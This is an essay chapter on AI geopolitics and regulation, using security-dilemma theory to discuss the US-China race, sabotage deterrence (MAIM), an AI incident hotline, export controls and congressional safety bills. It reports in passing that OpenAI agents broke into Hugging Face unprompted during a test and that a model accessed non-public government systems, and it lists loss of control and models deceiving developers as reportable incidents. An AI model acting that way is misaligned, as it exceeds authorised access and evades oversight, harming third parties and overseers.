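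## Good and bad states: the security dilemma

Rival companies can ask a government to slow them all down at once, but rival governments have no higher authority to ask. The political scientist John Herz described the result, the security dilemma, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). A state that fears attack builds up its power, which makes its neighbours less safe. They can't be sure that it only wants to protect itself, so they build up their own power, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. This can happen even if every state involved would rather live in peace.

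### Two states that would both rather not arm

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm or hold back. The table shows the value of each outcome to each state, with A's value first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Neither wants to conquer the other, so arming against a peaceful neighbour only wastes money. The worst outcome for each is to be unarmed while the other is armed.

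If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds, so if A sees a 40% chance that B will arm, A should arm. B makes the same calculation and also has to consider whether A is nervous about B.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter who doubts the others will run after a passing hare. Robert Jervis used the stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to ask when frightened states cooperate, and found that two conditions matter most.

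One is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state caught unprepared may lose everything, and whoever strikes first has a large advantage. If defending is easier, an unprepared state can probably hold out while it arms. If the value of being caught unprepared in the table rises from 0 to 1.5, A needs to be only one-third sure of B, instead of two-thirds.

The other condition is whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Fortresses can't be used to invade, so a state that builds only fortresses shows that it doesn't plan to attack. A tank division could be used to repel an invasion or to start one.

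| | Defence has the advantage | Offence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States can tell the two apart** | Very stable | Peaceful states can identify themselves, and an aggressor's preparations give some warning |
| **States can't tell them apart** | A security dilemma, but a mild one | The most dangerous case |

Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart because many capabilities are dual-use, and satellites can't observe model weights as they can tanks. It is harder to judge whether AI favors attack or defense. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the answer can change as both sides invest more. A moderately good tool for finding software flaws helps attackers, who need only one flaw that the defenders missed, but a tool that finds nearly every flaw helps defenders, who can repair them. If this is right, states have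 most to fear after the first kind of tool arrives and before the second does.

### Frightened states and greedy ones

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two accounts of why wars start. In the **spiral model**, each side is mainly afraid, so threats make the other side more afraid and lead it to arm more heavily. The remedy is reassurance. In the **deterrence model**, one side wants what the other has and will take it if the other looks weak. Concessions encourage the aggressor, as the Munich agreement of 1938 encouraged Hitler, so the remedy is to be strong and make that clear.

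The two models imply opposite policies, and each policy is dangerous if applied to the wrong state. Suppose your state chooses first and the other state sees your choice before making its own. A frightened state will hold back if you do and arm if you arm, while a greedy state will arm either way. Using the values in the first table, arming gets you 2 in both cases. Holding back gets you 4 if the other state is frightened and 0 if it is greedy, so holding back is better if the chance of greed is below 50%. But if being caught unarmed is a catastrophe worth −10, holding back is better only if that chance is below about 14%.

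Good and bad states both arm, so arming reveals little about motives. Jervis argued that leaders tend to think their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they assume that a rival who arms in response can't be afraid of them and must have hostile plans.

The British Foreign Office had this disagreement about Germany in 1907. Eyre Crowe, a senior official, wrote that Germany might be seeking to dominate Europe or might just be blundering without a plan, and that Britain should stand firm in either case. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the office, replied that foreigners reading British newspapers must see the British Empire as "some huge giant sprawling over the globe" that screamed whenever anyone came near. Crowe's advice is sensible if firmness does little harm when the other side is frightened, but the spiral model implies that it can do a great deal of harm.

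States can sometimes prove their intentions by doing something that a greedy state wouldn't. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe. A country planning to invade western Europe would have needed those tanks, so the cut was much more convincing than a speech about peace. But the Soviet Union could make this cut only because it could survive without those forces, and a state that thinks it is barely safe would find such a move too dangerous.

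### The trains of 1914

On 30 July 1914, a month after the murder of the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand, Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise. The army was huge but slow to assemble. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then move its troops east by rail before Russia was ready, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. Germany also could not mobilise and then wait, because its timetable required it to attack Liège, a Belgian fortress city and important railway junction, within days. It declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August.

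The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that no government wanted a general war in 1914 and that railway schedules forced one on them. His best example is from the evening of 1 August, when Kaiser Wilhelm, hoping that France might stay out, asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke refused, saying that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men. But a German general, Hermann von Staab, later wrote a book arguing that the railways could have done it. If Staab was right, Moltke was constrained partly by his own belief about what the railways could do.

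Other historians reject Taylor's account altogether. Fritz Fischer, in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961), used German archives to argue that the country's leaders had knowingly risked a great war in order to expand. Marc Trachtenberg's *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) found that statesmen in July 1914 generally understood that mobilising meant war, so the consequences of starting the trains didn't surprise them. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among several governments and comes closer to the spiral model.

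This dispute matters because the two views imply different lessons. Slower timetables and better communication might have prevented the war if Taylor was right. If Fischer was right, they might only have postponed it, and a clearer British threat to fight might have prevented it. Historians still disagree about what one government wanted, after a century and with most of the archives available, while an intelligence agency may have to make a similar judgment within a week.

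Everyone involved seems to have overestimated how well attacks would work. Machine guns and trenches soon gave defenders the advantage on the western front, where the line barely moved for years. The generals' belief in the offensive made their plans dangerous, whether or not that belief was correct.

### Finding hidden missiles

Nuclear peace depends largely on second-strike forces, the weapons that a country could still fire after a surprise attack. States protect these weapons mainly by hiding them in submarines or on trucks that move around. As long as some would survive, no rival has a good reason to strike first.

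AI could weaken this protection by combining data from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors to find what people would miss. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and a rival has a 50% chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the rival has only a 3% chance of locating all five. If its chance of locating each one rises to 90%, its chance of locating all five rises to 59%. A moderate improvement in detection can therefore make a first strike tempting when it would otherwise have been hopeless. The chances are probably not independent, since a method that finds one submarine of a given type may well find the others.

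An attacker would have to find and sink every submarine at once, because a single survivor could destroy the attacker's cities. AI can also help hide the submarines by planning routes or running decoys. So the danger may come less from AI that can find the missiles than from fear that it might. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, similarly concluded that AI's effect on nuclear stability would depend at least as much on what adversaries believed it could do as on what it actually could.

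A country with that fear can build more missiles, or prepare to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Launching on warning protects the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but it leaves only minutes to discover that the warning was false. The other country will struggle to reassure it, because a system that tracks missile trucks for early warning is also useful for destroying them, and nobody can prove that they have no secret algorithm.

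### Responsible and irresponsible nuclear states

Governments often respond to these fears by dividing countries into those that can be trusted with dangerous weapons and those that can't. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork among American nuclear weapons scientists, criticised this habit in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999). India and Pakistan had tested nuclear bombs the year before, which alarmed Western commentators in a way that American, British or French weapons rarely did.

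Gusterson examined four reasons people gave for the difference: poor countries can't afford the bomb, their rivalries make deterrence unstable, they lack the technical skill to keep weapons safe, and their leaders or armies are too reckless. He answered each with the record of the established nuclear powers. For instance, people worried that missiles would take only minutes to fly between India and Pakistan, but in the 1980s American missiles in West Germany were also only minutes from Soviet targets. As for technical skill, the United States had its own accidents and false alarms, including the near-misses that Sagan found in the archives.

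Gusterson argues that describing the danger as other people's immaturity makes the existing arsenals look natural and safe. Citizens of a state labelled "responsible" then have less reason to ask how often its bombers crash. This charge is more specific than hypocrisy, because he claims that the label itself weakens scrutiny of the largest arsenals, which are also the most likely to end civilisation.

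A double standard can still rest on a real difference, and some governments do have freer newspapers, more reliable courts and better locks on their warheads. Every new arsenal also adds another chance of an accident or a war, however badly the older nuclear powers have behaved. Gusterson's argument is therefore a weak case for letting more countries have nuclear weapons, but it gives a country strong reason to inspect its own as suspiciously as anyone else's.

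The argument carries over to AI rather easily. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the lead of American laboratories was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Attackers may well be using Chinese models, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face by themselves were American. An OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June, though EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Staying ahead of China does not protect against accidents of this kind, and may cause more of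 them if it means rushing tests.

### The case for keeping China behind

Amodei set out the argument for export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips. If China could get them, both China and the United States would have such AI, and China might gain the upper hand by devoting more of it to its armed forces. If China couldn't get them, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a while, and might use AI to make the lead last. Chips are a good place to intervene because a handful of companies in allied countries dominate production of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

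This is the deterrence model applied to AI. It has support, since the Chinese government censors its citizens, watches them closely and imprisons critics, and better AI would help it do all three. A defender can add that controls increase the American lead, and in the race model a larger lead lets the leader take more precautions.

But controls may also increase the enmity between the two countries, and in that model doubling both the lead and the enmity makes no one safer. In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. An official in Beijing could reasonably read that as a plan to hold back China's economy as well as its army, because both use the same chips.

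China's response so far fits both models. Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the best that China could buy under licence, but that China had ordered few while it tried to develop its own. AsiaOne adds that he thought China was probably many years behind. Supporters of controls will take this as proof that they work, while critics will say that they have given China a powerful reason to stop depending on American chips, after which the controls will have no effect. Both may be right, in which case what matters is how the United States uses the years it gains.

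In June 2026, Bessent called China's getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If he is right, being caught behind has a payoff of roughly −10, as in the earlier calculation, and even a 15% chance that China is greedy would justify racing.

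That calculation gave mutual arming a value of 2, which is reasonable if the worst result of an arms race is wasted money. If a race to build superintelligence is likely to end in disaster, the value of mutual arming might be −3. Holding back is then the better choice again, as long as the chance that China is greedy is below 50%. So people who agree about the Chinese government can still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how dangerous the race is.

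### Is there a race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at the University of Cambridge, warned of three dangers. First, talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution and cooperation look like defeat. Second, a real race can lead developers to neglect safety and governments to neglect diplomacy. Third, somebody might win, which would concentrate enormous power in the winner.

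Americans have believed in an imaginary race before. In the late 1950s many feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had no more than about 25 intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. The American build-up continued anyway, the Soviet Union later carried out a very large one of its own, and by the end of the 1960s the two countries were in a real arms race.

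In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that something similar was happening with AI. American companies and officials described a race with China to build superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage, but he found little evidence that the Chinese state was pursuing that goal. Its policies put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The idea of a race nevertheless helped companies that wanted less regulation, and it could become self-fulfilling if it led China to believe that the United States sought permanent dominance.

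Chinese policy documents support much of this. The "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet published in August 2025 is mainly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. But some Chinese companies have said they want to build superintelligence, including Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, said so a month after the plan came out. A state could also benefit from a race without announcing one, by following closely and taking over its companies' best work later. And a secret military programme would leave few traces in public documents.

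The claim that the race is a fiction was therefore well supported as a description of published Chinese policy in 2025, but less so as a forecast. If American developers ignore the claim and race anyway, China will probably start racing too, which would make the claim false.

If China were racing for superintelligence, its government would presumably direct most of its scarce chips to one or two laboratories, keep their best models secret and give the armed forces early access. If it mainly wanted economic growth, it would spread the chips widely and let companies publish their models. Chinese companies have published many models, which is some evidence against a race, though companies that are behind could also be doing this to win customers.

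### Threatening to sabotage each other's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that neither country would accept the other's victory. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state seemed about to gain control of the world through AI, or to lose control of the AI itself, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start with spying, then corrupt a training run or damage a data centre's power supply, and as a last resort bomb the site. Since every great power can do this to the others, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

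"Superintelligence Strategy" says that MAIM already roughly describes the world. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states make clear what would provoke them, build large data centres away from cities, and perhaps accept inspections. It also recommends keeping chips and model weights from terrorists and making the West less dependent on Taiwan for chips.

Superintelligence Strategy closely follows the good actor versus bad actor framing when it discusses terrorists, but not when it discusses great powers. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime it describes, works the same way whichever government is better, and it restrains the United States as much as China. The paper even treats losing control of an AI as grounds for foreign interference, whatever the system's developers intended.

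MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas MAIM requires a state to act beforehand, on its own judgement that a rival is getting too close. Suppose a dangerous bid for superintelligence is under way in 2% of the years in which a state looks for one, the state's spies detect 90% of real bids, and they raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of their alarms would be real. Nearly three-quarters of the sabotage would therefore hit projects that posed no such threat, and their owners would naturally see it as an attack.

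The threat also works only if sabotage is easier than protection, the condition under which Jervis thought peaceful states had most to fear. Sabotage could become too difficult if, for example, developers spread training over many hidden sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can fairly reply that states will be tempted to sabotage one another whether or not anyone writes a strategy about it, and that agreed limits are better than improvised ones. Their proposal for clear warnings and inspections would be useful even to someone who doubts the rest of the strategy.

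### A hotline for AI incidents

In September 2026 China and the United States took a small step of this kind during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official list of results, includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses almost the same wording but replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. Xinhua also reports that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

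Bessent explained the American aims in a speech on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The channel would let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. It was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", which is the kind of danger the spiral model describes.

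The channel makes sense only if both governments think that an AI system might do serious harm that its own country never intended. Suppose that an agent under test in California breaks into a Chinese electricity company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Engineers in China would see an intrusion from American computers and might well assume that the American government had ordered it. In Jervis's terms, the channel is meant to help each side distinguish an accident from an attack, and a quick warning through it could stop China from retaliating.

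But a government could easily fake a warning. If its hackers were caught, it could blame an AI system. To show that a warning was real, a government would have to hand over records that the other side could check, and those might reveal how its best models work. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even that.

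By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's view in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, eight years after setting up their first hotline. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. An AI agreement would have to define incidents that may involve no explosion and that the AI's own developer may not notice for days.

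The two countries' rivalry has continued alongside the talks. In September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent in AsiaOne, agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved". More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work.

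A state can believe its rival is greedy and still want to avoid a war over a mistake, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline during the Cold War. But the channel between the United States and China doesn't require either country to give up any progress in AI, so it is little evidence of whether they would accept limits that did. Their existing lines of communication don't have a good record either. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

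## Which framing leads to better policy

The United States and China have an incident channel because both governments expect that AI might do harm that nobody ordered. Critics of the good actor versus bad actor framing think that most policy still overlooks such harm. Their criticism concerns both what policymakers focus on and which laws and safeguards work best.

### Is attention skewed towards malicious people?

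Researchers at MIT keep a database of AI risks drawn from other people's lists. By March 2026, it held 1,725 risks from 74 lists (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorted an earlier set of 1,612 by intent. It classed 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. The other 31% were classed as neither, mostly because the original list did not specify intent. By this measure, people who write such lists consider unintended harm about as often as intended harm.

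Even the 34% of risks classed as intentional include more than the acts of malicious people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". This definition includes a company that goes ahead despite foreseeing a harmful side effect, and an AI system pursuing its own aims. Only 16% of the 1,612 risks fall under malicious actors and misuse, but competition between developers or states accounts for just 1%, or about 16 entries. Competition appears in 21% of the source documents, while malicious actors appear in 71%.

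These counts are a poor guide to importance. A rude chatbot and human extinction each count as one entry, and a popular risk is counted again whenever another list repeats it. The 16 entries on competition might describe the cause of half the danger or almost none of it. Such lists also don't determine what governments ban or fund.

Rules are better evidence. Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commit to analysing at least four kinds of risk from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Weapons and cyberattacks mainly involve misuse, manipulation may or may not, and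 loss of control can happen without anyone malicious. The code tells companies to consider other risks too, but pressure from rivals is not one of the four.

Google DeepMind's technical plan leaves out structural risks. Shah and colleagues say that these risks require new institutions, that they form a much bigger category than the others, and that each one often needs "a bespoke approach". The EU code has a similar reason to leave out competition, since no test of a single model can measure how much pressure its developer faces from rivals. But competition may go unaddressed if everyone who writes a plan leaves it to somebody else.

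Specialists in AI safety have not always considered malicious people the main danger. In August 2020, three researchers asked 135 of them what would be the most likely cause if AI brought about an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. In the results, published in 2021, the median estimates for deliberate misuse, war and each of three kinds of misaligned AI were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other causes was 20%. The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios 50% in total. Respondents disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one person put the chance at 70% or more. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and its respondents came from organisations that many people had joined because they worried about misalignment.

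In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse reported in September 2026 that members of both American parties were now proposing laws because they feared that developers were losing control of their models. One proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lieu's office describes it as a response to the lack of any law guaranteeing that companies can shut down a system that "slips out of human control". In November, Amodei listed five principles for AI legislation, none of which is about vetting users: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace overall.

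AI policy now addresses harm that involves no human bad actor, and may always have done so. Legislators treat AI systems themselves as adversaries, as well as malicious people. They have paid less attention to the pressure on developers to hurry, which can make both more dangerous.

### A world without malice and a world without hurry

If everybody who uses AI were harmless and stayed that way, including company executives and heads of state, criminals would stop using AI agents to steal data, and nobody would design a virus to kill people or plan a coup. Uber's car would still have hit Elaine Herzberg. OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face, because no person told them to. Pupils who let a chatbot write their essays still wouldn't learn to write.

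Competition would probably be milder in this world, since no developer would fear what a rival might do with powerful AI. But each would still want the profits, and any that fell behind would still be tempted to cut testing. Real vetting would achieve much less than this imaginary version, because it checks customers and usually not the people who run the company.

Some risks would remain even if people were as they are today but had no reason to cut corners. In that world, no company would lose money by testing for another six months, no country would fall behind, and no engineer would miss a promotion for raising an alarm. There would still be thieves, who aren't motivated by haste, and Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves. Careful scientists could still make a mistake like the one in the Castle Bravo calculation,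 and careful developers could still train a misaligned system if nobody knew how to detect the problem.

Much of gradual disempowerment would also continue if the race ended. A company that replaces its staff with AI that works better and costs less isn't cutting corners. Preventing that would require changing what companies gain from doing good work cheaply, a far bigger task than ending a race. "Structural risk" therefore covers some problems that more time would solve and others that it would only postpone.

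Malice and rushed development also make each other worse. Suppose attackers make one serious attempt a year, which succeeds only if a developer's safeguards fail. Suppose also that rushing raises the chance of that failure from 2% to 10%, and the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 5%.

| | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Attackers and rushing | 14.5% |
| No attackers | 5% |
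| No rushing | 3% |
| Neither | 1% |

With these invented numbers, ending the rush helps more than removing every attacker, because it also improves the safeguards. But if extra care could lower the failure rate only from 10% to 9%, ending the rush would leave a risk of almost 10%, and removing the attackers would help more. The choice therefore depends partly on how much misuse developers could prevent if they had more time. Even with extra care, no developer seems able to build safeguards that nobody can get around.

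### Comparing the instruments

No government can carry out either thought experiment, so it has to choose among partial measures.

| Instrument | Mainly reduces | Main cost | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access and closed weights | Misuse by outsiders | Honest users lose access | Concentration of power |
| Export controls | Access by rival states | Lost sales and research partners | Distrust between states |
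| Liability | Recklessness and negligence | Lawsuits, and caution about useful products | Secrecy about failures |
| Embedded evaluators | Faults that a developer misses or hides | Scarce experts, and more people who know secrets | False confidence, if the evaluators depend on the company |
| Pace limits | Rushing | Later benefits | The position of those who obey, if others don't |
| Incident reporting | Repeated failures | Staff time and sensitive disclosures | Little, unless trivial reports bury serious ones |
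| Hardening society's defences | Damage from attacks and accidents alike | Money and work in many organisations | Little, though poorer organisations may fall behind |

Vetted access and export controls sort people or countries into those who may have a capability and those who may not. The other instruments apply regardless of intent. None of these instruments does much about slow social change, such as people losing economic influence to machines. That would need other tools, such as taxes or the ownership of shares in AI companies.

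### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the American government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls its breadth unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

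The government seems to have feared that attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that another American company had reportedly warned officials of a way to do so. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the concerns, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

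Two weeks later the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and "certain trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos. Anthropic said the approved organisations ran and defended critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

This was a very crude version of the good actor versus bad actor framing, because nationality is a bad test of intent. The order as written would have kept the models from a Canadian engineer protecting a hospital and left them available to a ransomware gang in Ohio. It also locked out some of the people who were supposed to make the models safe. The order did a great deal of harm for almost no benefit if the danger was as small as Anthropic claimed. If the danger was as large as officials feared, acting within hours was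 sensible, although it would have been better to start with a list of trusted defenders than to end with one.

The order's legal basis was also doubtful. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had told companies for years that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

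Just Security raises a different worry. The government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, which it had designated a supply-chain risk in February, so some people suspected a grudge, and nobody outside the government could check whether they were right. An official who may decide in private which users are trustworthy can also use that power against a company he dislikes, even if the first decision was honest. Restricting access can therefore concentrate power in the state as well as in a developer.

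The directive came ten days after an executive order that had promised not to create compulsory licensing for AI models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April amount to licensing anyway. Part of the problem was the lack of a suitable law. Just Security notes that the department may have been able to respond only through private, one-off orders. In an August letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), a group of senators asked for public rules set by statute. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

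### Three proposals in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had produced three serious proposals for such a law, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy,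 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft.

These proposals mostly don't depend on judging who is good. A licence under MONITOR would depend on whether a model was safe to release, and government evaluators under SAFE would visit companies regardless of their reputation. Testing before internal use is particularly important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had them, when a law that began at release would not yet have applied.

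SAFE is also the only one of the three that deals directly with haste. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

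Licensing could create a structural problem of its own by reducing the number of developers, since a large company can pay lawyers and testers to get a model approved, while a new one may not be able to. Having fewer developers makes it easier for them to agree on precautions but gives each remaining company more power. Exempting small models would help, as long as the threshold were updated as those models became more capable.

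### Punishing failures and learning from them

Liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it. It suits the many harms that come from neither malice nor bad luck, because a court can find a company negligent without proof that anyone wanted to hurt people. SAFE would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

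Liability works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company's is at most $1 billion. The company would therefore expect to save money by not spending $3 billion on precautions that would eliminate the danger. Liability also fails if the disaster destroys the company or kills the people who would have sued it. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate disasters, but no insurer could cover the largest.

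A company that expects to be sued may also hide its mistakes, and then nobody else learns from them. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The regulator generally won't fine or suspend someone who reports an unintended violation within ten days, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. American law also keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue, but their lawyers have to prove the case without those conclusions.

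AI law could do the same by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists four kinds: theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four don't require actual harm.

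That is the most useful feature of the definition. Uber's cars had dozens of crashes and other incidents before one killed somebody, and OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that waits for serious harm learns of the danger too late. But companies can report only what they notice, and no reporting rule would catch a harm that builds up gradually, such as a generation of pupils learning less than their parents did.

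### Who pays the inspectors?

Outside evaluators can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to mention. Their value depends on how freely they can report bad news. Karpf complained that Anthropic's evaluators are there with the company's permission, a complaint that wouldn't apply to government inspectors under SAFE. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verifiers. If developers choose and pay them, a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one.

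Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

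Auditors in this experiment reported more accurately once telling the truth no longer lost them business, as a structural view of risk would predict. Nobody had to replace dishonest auditors with honest ones. AI is harder to measure than smoke, so repeating a few tests might not reveal as much. Still, adding a central fund and random assignment to either bill would cost little. The July version of FRONTIER already included annual reports on whether the audit industry remained independent.

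Government inspectors may also hope for a job at the company they inspect, or answer to politicians who want the country's AI industry to win. Letting evaluators publish their findings, with only narrow exceptions for dangerous details, would give outsiders some protection against both.

### Speed limits and competition law

Developers who want to slow down together face legal as well as practical problems. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

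American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, because customers usually end up paying more for less. Saying in public that a slowdown would be good isn't normally an agreement, and companies have broad freedom to ask the government for new laws, even ones that would reduce competition. So the lawsuit looks weak if it rests on public statements alone. But if the companies privately promised one another to delay their next models, they would face much greater legal risk.

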